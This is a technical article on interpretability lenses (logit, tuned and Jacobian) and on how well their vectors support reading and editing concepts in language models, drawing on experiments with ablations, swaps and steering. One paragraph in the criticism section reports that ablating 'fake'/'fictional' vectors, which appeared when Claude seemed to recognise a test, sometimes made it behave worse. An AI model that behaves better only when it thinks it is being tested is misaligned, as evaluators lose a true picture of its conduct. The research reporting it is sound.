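The logit lens can favour the input token instead of upcoming words when a model ties its embedding and unembedding matrices. In such a model, the hidden state starts out as the input token's own lens vector, and the lens favours upcoming words only once later layers have outweighed that vector with something closer to a prediction. This may explain why the logit lens so often returned the input token when Belrose and colleagues tried it on BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, which both tie their matrices.

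### The training target of the tuned lens

The tuned lens learns to match the model's final distribution, and a short calculation shows what this implies for words the model uses without saying them. Among all possible readouts $q(h)$ of a hidden state, the one with the lowest average KL divergence from the final output is

$$q^*(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[p_{\text{final}} \mid h\big],$$

the average final output over all occasions on which the state is $h$. An affine map can only approximate this, but training pushes towards it. Take the question whose unspoken step is Mars and whose answer is "red". If the model ends up almost certain of "red", a lens that splits its probability evenly between "Mars" and "red" pays a penalty of 1 bit, while a lens that puts everything on "red" pays nothing. Training thus penalises the lens for showing the intermediate concept.

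This fits the early "red" that Gurnee and colleagues saw in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, at layer 38 on a scale where 100 is full depth. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the tuned lens also gave the next letter for a protein sequence and whitespace for a poem. Their explanation is that the lens uses early signals to predict the kind of token the answer will be, then outputs the most likely token of that kind.

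They also ran a systematic comparison on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required a known intermediate concept that appeared neither in the input nor as the predicted output. The team counted how often that concept ranked among a lens's top words at any layer. The tuned lens did worse than the logit lens overall and recovered almost none of the concepts on two sets, word association and poetry. On those sets the team read the hidden state at a full stop and at a line break, where the next token says little about the content. This puts any method that predicts the next token at a disadvantage, but it also shows how closely the tuned lens follows the next token. The logit lens uses the same unembedding matrix without the extra training and recovered more of the concepts, which suggests that much of the tuned lens's bias comes from its training objective.

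In early layers, the tuned lens's learned matrix $A_\ell$ barely changes the state. In layers 0 to 33, the logit-lens and tuned-lens vectors for the same token had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The two lenses still gave very different readouts, but the difference fell to nearly zero when Gurnee and colleagues removed the tuned lens's constant vector $b_\ell$. The tuned lens's advantage in predicting the output from these layers therefore came from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text.

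A constant vector can raise the scores of "the" and "of" whatever the model has read. This may explain the common words that Gupta and colleagues found at the top of early tuned-lens readings and interpreted as the model's first guesses. If the same effect occurs in the open models they studied, many of these guesses come from the lens rather than the model. The evidence for this effect comes from a different model, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

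The constant does not affect the edit direction. Where $A_\ell$ is close to the identity, the tuned lens may therefore predict the output much better than the logit lens but still produce nearly the same edit.

### What the last layers do to the state

Both lenses convert every hidden state into the format of the last layer, where the model's state has become a prediction of the next token. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. At the fragment "ook" inside "crookedly", the Jacobian lens gave "orange" across a range of layers, then "edly", the next piece of the word, in the final few.

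The same switch appeared in their averages. The share of positions at which the lens's top word matched the model's next token rose slowly through the middle layers and steeply after about layer 92. The top word persisted from one position to the next in the middle layers, then stopped doing so. These measures depend on the Jacobian lens, which must converge on the model's output near the end, so the lens itself produces part of the rise. But the abrupt change in covariance at the last layer of many models is also evidence of a switch, and it can be measured without a lens.

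Gurnee and colleagues usually stop their lens at the second-to-last layer. Including the final layer sometimes added noise to the readings, perhaps because that layer specialises in calibrating next-token probabilities and holds less meaning.

This is why the unembedding matrix has no separate entry for a word the model represents but is not about to output. The model applies this matrix only to final states, and training adjusts it to detect "orange" in a final state only when "orange" comes next. The logit lens could still detect the unspoken "Mars" before the last layers, probably because the model represents it there in a direction that partly overlaps with the one for outputting it. The output bias is therefore weaker where the model stores a concept in roughly the form it would use to output it.

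### Do different methods edit in the same direction?

Bhalla and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the edits $\hat x' - x$ that different methods made for the same topic, using ten topics such as "coffee", "chess" and "New York". The logit lens and tuned lens made highly similar edits. Probes and steering vectors also made edits similar to each other's, probably because both methods were derived from the same sentences. SAE edits were somewhat similar to those of probes and steering vectors but nearly perpendicular to the lens edits, even when all the methods succeeded.

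Bhalla and colleagues speculate that SAEs, probes and steering vectors favour text the model has already read, while the lenses favour the next token. They built their steering vectors by averaging activations over all tokens of each sentence, which supports this explanation. In a twelve-token sentence with "coffee" in the middle, only one position comes immediately before the word, while about half come at or after it. The average therefore mostly reflects that the text is about coffee or has mentioned it.

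An SAE's training objective doesn't favour words the model is about to say, but the feature labels could introduce a bias towards the input, since they are usually based on texts that activate the feature. A researcher who searches the labels for "coffee" will then find features that respond to coffee in the input.

The template lens, which Gurnee and colleagues built for another purpose, gives indirect support. It also derives a word's direction from average hidden states, but takes each state from the end of a passage that leads up to the word without containing it. Its readings sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens's do. So averaged activations can also have an output bias if they come from just before the word. The test is imperfect because the template lens also whitens its averages.

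There are other possible reasons for the low similarity. One is reconstruction error, which the difference $\hat x' - x$ includes for lenses and SAEs but not for probes or steering vectors. A rough calculation can show how much it matters. Bhalla and colleagues print a successful logit-lens edit on Gemma 2 with an edit distance of 0.6. The average reconstruction error there is 0.52 and is perpendicular to the deliberate part of the edit, which leaves

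$$\sqrt{0.6^2 - 0.52^2} \approx 0.30$$

for the deliberate part, half the total length. For an SAE edit with a distance of 0.9 and an error of 0.38, the same calculation leaves about 0.82, or 91% of the total. If the two deliberate parts pointed in exactly the same direction and the errors were unrelated, the measured cosine would be about $0.5 \times 0.91 = 0.45$. Reconstruction error could therefore roughly halve the similarity, but it could not by itself bring a perfect match close to zero. It may also exaggerate the agreement between the two lenses, whose decoders can discard much the same part of the state.

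Whitening is harder to rule out. A pseudoinverse edit follows a whitened unembedding vector, whereas a steering vector is a plain difference of averages, and the two directions can differ even for the same concept. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between a covariance-adjusted one and the plain mean difference, using truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The direction that best detected a concept differed from the one that best changed it in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference. The gap remained when probing and steering used matched texts, so the choice of past or future text cannot be the only cause. This result is also a reason not to treat probes and steering vectors as one group, even if Bhalla and colleagues found their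 directions similar.

Low cosines are also common in general. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports cosines of only 0.12 to 0.20 between directions that detect a behaviour and directions that control it, across four models. Chance level is about 0.02 in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The paper also found that the cosine does not predict how easily a behaviour can be steered. A near-perpendicular pair of edits therefore shows that two methods differ, but not that one relates to earlier text and the other to upcoming text. To establish that, researchers have to test what each direction responds to and what it causes.

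### Features that detect and features that promote

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, distinguish the inputs that activate an SAE feature from the outputs the feature makes more likely. One of their features responds to sentences about competition in business and finance, but promotes the word "war". Together, the inputs and outputs suggest "trade war" or "bidding war", which a label based on only one of them would miss.

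They compared two kinds of feature description, one based on the texts that activate the feature most and the other on applying the logit lens to the feature's direction. They tested the input side by having a language model write sentences that should or should not activate the feature according to its description. They tested the output side by amplifying the feature and two random ones, then having a model pick the generated texts that matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

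Activating texts gave better descriptions of inputs, and the logit lens gave better descriptions of outputs. For neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, descriptions from activating texts passed the input test 85.6% of the time, against 71.2% for the logit lens. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, descriptions from the logit lens passed the output test 56.5% of the time, against 49.2% for activating texts. The logit lens's output descriptions were worse in early layers.

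But the two sides often overlap. Gur-Arieh and colleagues read both kinds of description for 100 Gemma features and found them similar in 41% of cases. In 23% the logit lens gave a more general version of the same concept, in another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together, and in 13% they had no clear relation. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so these figures may overstate how often the two sides agree.

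Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned the distinction into two scores. They apply the logit lens to a feature's direction and keep the top 20 tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{edited}} - P_{\text{original}}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{V}\Big)\,p ,$$

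where $r$ and $p$ are the rank and probability of the best-placed token from the list, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary.

They scored 100 features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. Few features scored high on both.

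Features with high input scores behave differently in an edit from features with high output scores. For example, a feature in layer 8 responded to "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately did not bring the word into the text, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair", and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

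Features that scored high on both often had the first kind of effect. One in layer 18 had "contact" as its top logit-lens token, but the edited text kept mentioning "lenses". This is the best evidence for Bhalla and colleagues' explanation, because adding such a direction makes the model continue as though it had just read the word. The same effect may also explain a problem in their experiments. They found that a feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes encoded "beans" and attributed this to noisy labels, but a feature that responds to "coffee" and promotes the words that usually follow it would give the same result.

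The pattern across layers fits their explanation less well. Their Gemma 2 2B experiments included a set of directions available only for layer 20 of 26, where most SAE features have low input scores. If their SAE edits used that layer too, the features they chose by label must have been exceptions.

Choosing features by output score improved steering. Without a filter, the edited texts, which were up to 20 tokens long, contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 words from the feature's list. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while random subsets of the same size brought no significant gain. Counting these words favours the filter, because the output score uses the same list of 20 tokens.

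AxBench, a benchmark that scores edited texts for concept, fluency and instruction-following, is a more independent test. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement on it for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, but they compare their results with scores published by the benchmark's creators. In Arad and colleagues' own runs, the best filter raised the unfiltered score by 86% at layer 20 (from 0.293 to 0.546) and by 21% at layer 31 (from 0.387 to 0.470).

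*From Input to Output* (2026) later reported a less favourable result for the output-score filter. It selected features for Gemma 2 2B using evidence about both their inputs and their outputs. Averaged across strictness levels, this method's score was 30.5% higher than the output-score filter's and 23.2% higher than the score with no filter. If both percentages use the same measure, the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter. Knowing what a feature promotes evidently helps, but a single score from one neutral prompt doesn't measure this reliably.

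### What an editor can reach

A lens vector is close to a pure output feature, which is useful for putting a particular word in the text. A lens edit for "yoga" led Gemma 2 to continue a sentence about its next holiday with a trip to Costa Rica and the yoga retreats there. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that the two lenses are mostly not useful for intervention, but that claim is too strong for edits of this kind.

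The survey's claim is more accurate for things the model has understood but does not plan to say. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 read a passage set in the past and predict the next word. The predicted word fit the tense, but "past" never appeared in the Jacobian lens's readings. When they asked the model when the events took place, "past" did appear while it was reading the same passage. The model used the tense in both cases, but represented it in a form close to the word only in the second. Ablating the vector for "past" in the first case would therefore remove little. The same problem arises in the models that held a correct count in directions almost perpendicular to the number tokens.

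A lens edit doesn't signal to the model that a word has already occurred, except at the very first layer of a model with tied input and output embeddings. There, adding the raw lens vector for "coffee" mixes in the vector the model uses when it reads "coffee", so the edit acts partly as a change to the input. A pseudoinverse edit doesn't have this effect, because whitening turns the vector away from the input embedding.

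## Whether lens vectors are directions the model computes with

A lens can correctly predict a model's output from a direction in the hidden state that later layers don't use. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state always have the same value in ordinary text, and the later layers use only the first. A lens that relies on the second number will predict the output just as well as one that relies on the first, but raising the second number will change the lens's prediction without changing the model's output. To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers have to change the hidden state along it and measure the effect on the output.

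### Causal basis extraction

Belrose and colleagues tested this on the tuned lens. They used a search they call causal basis extraction to find the directions that most influence the lens's output, then erased those directions from the model's own hidden states.

To erase a direction $v$ of length 1, they set the state's component along it to the average over the dataset:

$$r(h, v) = h + \big(\overline{h \cdot v} - h \cdot v\big)\,v .$$

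Mean ablation replaces the state's component along $v$ with its average across texts, which removes the information it carried about the particular text. If the average is far from zero, setting the component to zero instead could produce a state unlike any the model normally computes.

The influence of $v$ on a function $f$ is the average KL divergence between the outputs before and after the erasure:

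$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\big].$$

Here $f$ can be the lens or the model's remaining layers. The search finds the vector with the greatest influence on the lens, then the most influential vector perpendicular to it, and so on. Each step is a separate optimisation over 131,072 tokens, so a full set of directions takes a lot of computation.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the influence of these directions on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with their influence on the model. No direction influenced the lens strongly but the model weakly. Directions with almost no influence on the lens still affected the model, and erasing even the least influential one changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

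Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the lens and the model change in the same way. They replaced the part of the state along the ten most influential directions with the same part from another, randomly chosen text. They compared the change in the lens's probabilities with the change in the model's, giving more weight to tokens to which the model gave higher probability. In Pythia 160M, the two changes agreed more closely in later layers, and the tuned lens matched the model somewhat better than the logit lens did at every layer.

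The tuned lens therefore relies on directions that matter for predicting the next token. This is only indirect evidence about word edits. The search chooses directions for their total effect on the lens's predictions, so they are not lens vectors, which each belong to a particular word. A direction that separates English from computer code, for example, could strongly influence both the lens and the model but be useless for inserting "coffee". The experiment also did not look for intermediate concepts.

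### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, derives its directions from how the model responds to small changes. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. In $\partial h_L/\partial h_\ell$, where $h_L$ is the final hidden state, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number of the final hidden state changes as the $j$-th number at layer $\ell$ changes. A change at position $t$ can affect the final state at $t$ and at every later position $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues average over all these pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

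$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\sum_{t \le t'} \frac{\partial h_L^{(p,t')}}{\partial h_\ell^{(p,t)}} .$$

Here $p$ is the prompt and $N$ is the number of terms in the sum.

The lens applies this matrix to the hidden state, then the usual normalisation and unembedding:

$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix $I$, this is the logit lens. The residual connections show what the logit lens leaves out. The final state at a position is $h_\ell$ plus the updates from all later layers, so its derivative is

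$$\frac{\partial h_L^{(t)}}{\partial h_\ell^{(t)}} = I + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1}\frac{\partial F_k(h_k)}{\partial h_\ell^{(t)}} .$$

The logit lens keeps $I$ and drops the sum, which describes how the later layers respond to the change. It also leaves out effects at later positions, which a change can reach only through attention. Fewer than 2% of the position pairs in a 128-token prompt have $t' = t$, but these pairs contribute disproportionately to the average. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that the largest derivatives are concentrated in same-position pairs and at a few positions.

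In the example of the two identical numbers, the derivative with respect to the unused number is zero, so the Jacobian lens ignores it. The tuned lens may not ignore it, because it learns from correlations. Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, explains the difference with the concept "basketball". A map fitted to ordinary text learns what the final state usually contains when the model represents "basketball", including related ideas that later layers add. The derivative measures the effect of adding slightly more "basketball", a change too small to trigger that later processing.

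Because the lens averages effects over contexts, it misses a direction that raises a word's score in half of them and lowers it equally in the other half. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) derives that the directions that survive averaging are those whose effects grow across layers and are consistent across positions and contexts. In open models, the lens's directions had more of these properties than random directions did. The derivative also describes only very small changes, and a useful edit may be large enough that later layers respond differently.

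The lens needs no training, but computing it takes one backward pass per hidden-state dimension for each prompt. Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 prompts were enough to beat the other two lenses, and that using more gave modest gains.

### Recovering, ablating and swapping concepts

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, which covered multi-hop questions, word association, translation between languages, the order of arithmetic operations, poetry and misspelled words. They scored each lens by how highly it ranked the intermediate concept, where a score of 1 means the lens always ranked it first.

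The Jacobian lens had the highest score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-hop questions and word association, but large on the other four.

These scores measure how well each lens reads the hidden state, so the team also made two kinds of edit to test whether the model computes with the lens vectors. In the ablation test, they removed the intermediate concept's lens vector from the hidden state and measured the KL divergence between the model's original and new outputs. On multi-hop questions, removing Jacobian-lens vectors changed the output about twice as much as removing logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors.

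The swap test replaced the intermediate concept with another and measured how often the model's top answer changed to match. Jacobian-lens swaps succeeded substantially more often than those with either of the other lenses at all three model scales tested. On 50 two-hop questions, Jacobian-lens swaps succeeded 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal's name appeared in the prompt.

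In both the ablation and swap tests, the size of the edit depends on how much of each lens vector the state contains. Some of the Jacobian lens's advantage could therefore come from larger edits rather than better directions. Comparing edits of equal length along each lens's vectors would distinguish between these explanations.

A swap could also succeed without changing any intermediate step. If the vector for "spider" contained some of the vector for "8", swapping in "ant" might insert some "6". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. If the intermediate swap worked only by inserting the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the intermediate concept before it had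 computed the answer.

Another experiment built a probe for each intermediate concept without using a lens. The team averaged hidden states over prompts that implied the concept in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split each probe into a sum of up to 25 Jacobian-lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance.

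| What the team swapped | Prompts where the answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| Jacobian-lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| Lens part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The remainder contained most of the variance but had less than half the effect, and most of that effect disappeared when the edit could not change the lens coordinates in later layers. This is the best evidence that the model computes with directions close to these lens vectors. The evidence comes from 90 two-hop questions, all with intermediate concepts that the team could name.

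### The best predictor is not the best handle

The tuned lens predicted Sonnet 4.5's next token better than the other lenses at every depth. The Jacobian lens predicted it worst, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens through most of the model. But the Jacobian lens works best for editing an intermediate concept, and the tuned lens does no better than the logit lens in the ablation test.

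In the spider example, a lens that reads "8" in the middle layers predicts the output well. But the model gets from "spider" to "8" by recalling a fact about spiders. Inserting "6" changes the answer but not what the model recalls, which changes only if "spider" is edited.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) gives a more extreme example, using a Jacobian lens to skip 39 layers of the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The lens's top word matched the model's final output only 2% of the time, because the effects of most directions vary between prompts and cancel in the average. Yet when the prompt asked about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the lens could still recover "Italy" across the same jump. Wang and Reid therefore judge a lens by whether it ranks a particular concept highly and whether an edit along that concept's direction has the expected effect,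 rather than by how well it matches the output.

An informal replication reported that the Jacobian lens does not work on GPT-2, judging it by how well it predicted tokens. The lens ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It was fitted on only 30 text sequences, although increasing this to 150 made little difference in the small model. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens predicts the next token poorly. In the replication, it was also worse than the logit lens at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead. This counts more against the lens, because it averages over effects on later positions. But the replication did not look for intermediate concepts or make any edits, so it is weak evidence about editing. Also, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

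### Where swaps fail

If a lens vector stands for a concept in general, the same swap should work for any question about that concept. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four question templates for each category. For example, they swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. At strength 1, the model gave the answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength raised this to 101.

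Swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries but in none of 48 for number words. They sometimes worked for months and rarely for animals, succeeding in 34 of 96 trials across those two categories. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, but the intended answer often appeared lower in its ranking.

The edits failed mostly when the hidden state had a low cosine similarity with the original concept's lens vector before the edit. Number words had the lowest similarity. The model may handle small numbers using directions that the lens doesn't find, or its number representations may not line up with the vectors for number tokens. The second explanation is plausible because some models held a correct count in a direction almost perpendicular to the number-token vectors.

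However, number vectors do work in some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage with lines of about 46 characters and swapped the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. Claude's answer changed from "46" to "65" when they asked for the line width, but it still broke lines at the same place when they asked it to continue the passage. Results were similar across eleven passages.

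In the line-break task, the lens showed no numbers. The lens can also show a concept in a task that doesn't depend on it. When the passage was in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens's readings whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The same happened across the eight passages tested. The model must also represent the language somewhere else, in a form the swap doesn't affect.

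The effect of removing a vector can also depend on the layer. The team wrote 63 prompts that implied something without naming it. One described a trip with croissants and the Louvre, implying France. Removing the vector for "France" at layers 75–92 of 100 made the model less likely to output "France". Removing it at layers 38–54 barely affected the model's ability to name the country. But when the team asked for a country that the sentence was *not* describing, removing the vector at these earlier layers made the model about five times as likely to answer "France" by mistake. The model apparently used the earlier representation to avoid the word.

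### Which lens suits which edit

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, compared logit-lens and Jacobian-lens edits on the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. They showed the model five worked examples and then a question, such as "France", where the right answer was "Paris".

The experiments used two kinds of edit. A push takes the lens vector of a new answer, such as "Tokyo", scales it to the length of the hidden state at the last token, and adds it to that state. It succeeds if "Tokyo" becomes the top prediction. A swap replaces "France" with "Japan" in the hidden state at the word "France" and succeeds if the model then answers "Tokyo". The entire hidden state for "Japan" was also copied from another prompt to see how much a single edit could achieve.

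| Task | Logit-lens push works from | Jacobian-lens push works from | Jacobian-lens swap succeeds | Copying the whole state succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | layer 7 | layer 28 | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | layer 6 | layer 30 | 45% | 95% |
| Word to antonym | layer 7 | layer 22 | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | layer 8 | layer 27 | 1% | 88% |

A push counts as working from the first layer where it succeeds on at least 90% of items. The swap column gives the result at the best layer.

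The logit lens was much better for pushes. Its vector is the direction the output step uses to score the word, and the residual connections carry it from the last token to the output almost unchanged.

Jacobian-lens swaps worked better than logit-lens swaps on the two factual tasks. At the layers where Jacobian-lens swaps worked best, logit-lens swaps succeeded only 2% and 16% of the time. Random edits of the same size as the Jacobian-lens swaps succeeded at most 1% of the time, so a disturbance of that size is not enough by itself. However, the logit-lens swaps may have been smaller, since each swap scales with how much of the old word's vector is in the state.

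The two lenses' vectors for the same word were nearly perpendicular in early layers, with an average cosine of 0.06 at layer 8. The cosine rose to 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33, where Jacobian-lens pushes also worked. Gurnee and colleagues saw a similar convergence in Sonnet 4.5. The choice of lens therefore matters most in the early and middle layers.

Edits with either lens swapped antonyms or translations no more than 7% of the time. Copying the whole state usually worked, so the state contained the information, but the Jacobian lens did not recover it. At a country's own token, the lens ranked the country first or second among all words from layer 1. In the antonym and translation tasks, it ranked words only about 200th at their own tokens at layer 4.

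Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to averaging. A country's name has much the same effect in most contexts, but the effect of "flat", which has 24 senses in the WordNet dictionary, depends on which sense applies. Words with more senses did rank lower, with correlations of 0.45 for antonyms and 0.71 for translations. They suggest checking, before any Jacobian-lens swap, that the lens shows the word at its own token.

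### Readable in two places, used in one

Zahedi and colleagues also found a case where the same word could be read at two tokens but could be used to steer the model at only one. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Gemma needs to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The Jacobian lens showed "Texas" among its top five words at the "Dallas" token from layer 6, and showed it again at the last token from layer 23.

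At the city token, using the Jacobian lens to swap the state for another gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs, compared with 38% for the logit lens. At the last token, the Jacobian-lens swap gave the new capital in at most 8%. In the Dallas example, the last-token swap made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento", so the edit changed the word the model was about to output but not the fact it retrieved. A reading of "Texas" at the last token is correct, but it doesn't identify where the model uses Texas to find Austin.

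The results for cities outside the United States are harder to interpret. Country swaps at the city token succeeded in 98% of pairs. Yet at the last token, the capital became readable no later than the country in 77% of cases, which would fit a direct, memorised link from city to capital. The swap may have worked because the vector for a country also contains some information about its capital. Comparing it with a direct swap of the capital at the same token and layer would help to test this explanation.

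### Replications and criticism

The *Review*, by the interpretability researcher Nanda, is one of several commentaries that Anthropic invited and published together as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026). It includes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens built from 25 prompts.

Nanda and two collaborators reproduced the multilingual and misspelling results, for both reading and editing. Swapping items that the model had chosen to name had a weak positive effect. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda thinks could be because the replication contained mistakes or used a less capable model.

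Their multi-hop result raises the most doubt about intermediate swaps. Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, the opposite of what the spider example would suggest. Nanda suspects the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. If "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for French things, the model may combine that direction with "capital city" without first working out "France". Nanda does not think this explains the original results in Claude, because intermediate swaps there took effect earlier than answer swaps and worked better in the middle layers.

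Nanda accepts that the Jacobian lens is better than the logit lens for finding intermediate concepts, but expects errors in its vectors to matter more for editing than for reading. If a vector only partly matches a concept, ablating it removes only part of the concept. A researcher can compensate by subtracting more of the vector, but this also subtracts more of the part unrelated to the concept.

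Their own experiments on Qwen fit this prediction. On ambiguous sentences, the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean". Ablating these tokens' vectors had little effect. Subtracting larger multiples of the vectors made the model less likely to recognise puns and other wordplay, even when they counted only coherent, relevant replies. For example, the edited model read "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a comment on nutrition. Nanda describes these results as preliminary, since strong edits may reduce the model's abilities in ways that a coherence check doesn't detect.

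Nanda also questions ablation experiments in which the model writes a long response. Gurnee and colleagues removed vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which appeared when Claude seemed to recognise a test, and found that the model sometimes behaved worse. The edit may have stopped the model from recognising the test, or it may only have stopped the model from writing those words, and that alone would change the rest of the response. The two-hop experiments avoid this problem because they measure a single next token.

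Evidence from a wider range of models supports the view that Jacobian-lens vectors affect the output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports adding these vectors halfway through 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of the models, adding a word's vector made that word the most likely of 1,500 candidates for 92–100% of the words tested. In Qwen3-8B, the success rate was 52% at the halfway point and 98.7% at a later layer. The changes in other words' probabilities also had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the changes predicted from the lens vectors, compared with 0.01–0.04 when the words were shuffled.

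Two differences between the experiments may explain why these edits succeeded while middle-layer Jacobian-lens pushes failed in Gemma. Zahedi and colleagues edited only the last token, whereas the 19-model experiment edited every position from the 16th onward. The Jacobian lens includes effects on later positions, and these can add up when the edit covers many tokens. The word in the 19-model experiment also had to outrank only 1,499 candidates rather than the whole vocabulary. Even with these differences, that experiment measured whether the vectors promote words, not whether the model reasons with them.

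*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a smaller study, is less favourable to editing. It used the Jacobian lens on Minerva-7B and concluded that the lens was mainly useful for reading activations. The edits reduced the quality of 3 of 25 responses. This is weak evidence because 18 of the 25 prompts came from one category and the automatic scoring of the edits was unreliable.

Wang and Reid's experiments on looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, show that an edit can fail even when the lens vector is a direction the model uses. In Ouro-2.6B, each loop tends to reconstruct the original concept, so an edit lasts only if the researcher repeats it in every remaining loop. In Huginn-0125, redirecting a concept that the model had computed itself changed the word it output 98% of the time, but inserting a new concept never made the model output that concept in 97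 attempts.

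## How lens edits compare with other methods and with prompting

A lens vector represents a word the model is about to output, so a lens edit should be good at putting that word into a text. Bhalla and colleagues compared lens edits with edits that use SAEs, probes and steering vectors, and with a prompt that asks the model to write about a given topic. The lens edits did better than most of the other edits but worse than the prompt.

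### The experiment

The team tested GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten topics: "beauty", "chess", "coffee", "dogs", "football", "New York", "pink", "San Francisco", "snow" and "yoga". A program can easily detect these words in a text, and the models' vocabularies contain tokens for the words or parts of them.

The 210 open-ended prompts cover poetry, travel, nature, journaling, science and the arts, and include "Check out this haiku I wrote:" and "What is your favorite dad joke?" The team avoided prompts with one right answer because a model can't sensibly mention unicorns, for example, while solving an integral. They therefore regard their results as a kind of upper bound on how well the methods work.

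A researcher could repeat the test as follows.

1. Choose a layer to edit. The team used layer 9 of GPT-2 small, layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 18 of Llama 2 7B.
2. Find a direction for each topic. The lenses use the topic's own token. For SAEs, search Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE features, for a label that matches the topic. For probes and steering vectors, collect contrasting sentences. The team wrote examples by hand and had ChatGPT expand them to 200 pairs.
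3. Let the model write 30 tokens after each prompt while the edit is active, and repeat this at several strengths. Pairing every prompt with every topic gives 2,100 texts per method, model and strength.
4. Generate texts without any edit, and texts from a prompt that tells the model to talk about the topic.
5. Score all the texts with the metrics below.

On Gemma 2, the team also tested ReFT-r1, a set of directions trained both to detect labelled concepts and to steer text towards them. The comparison includes no tuned lens for Gemma 2, no SAE for Llama 2, and no prompting baseline for GPT-2 small, which was not trained to follow instructions.

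### What the metrics measure

The intervention success rate is the share of texts that contain the topic word or phrase, so it depends on text length. If every token had an independent 2.3% chance of being the topic word, about half of 30-token texts and 90% of 100-token texts would contain it. Success rates from experiments with different text lengths are therefore not comparable. A repeat of the test also needs a count of how often the word appears without an edit, because a model given a prompt about nature may write "snow" anyway.

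The intervened token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the topic's tokens, whether or not it writes them. Measuring it can reveal an effect too weak to change the text. Every method raised this probability. It reached 0.5 with the other methods but stayed several orders of magnitude lower with SAEs.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored each text's coherence, meaning whether it was grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt. Bhalla and colleagues plot coherence against success rate because a text consisting only of the word "coffee" would do well on success rate alone.

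Normalised edit distance, the length of the change relative to the original hidden state, puts all the edits on one scale. The strength $\alpha$ is not comparable across methods because it multiplies a different quantity in each. On Gemma 2, strengths ranged from 1 to 5 for SAEs, 3 to 6 for steering vectors, and 200 to 350 for probes.

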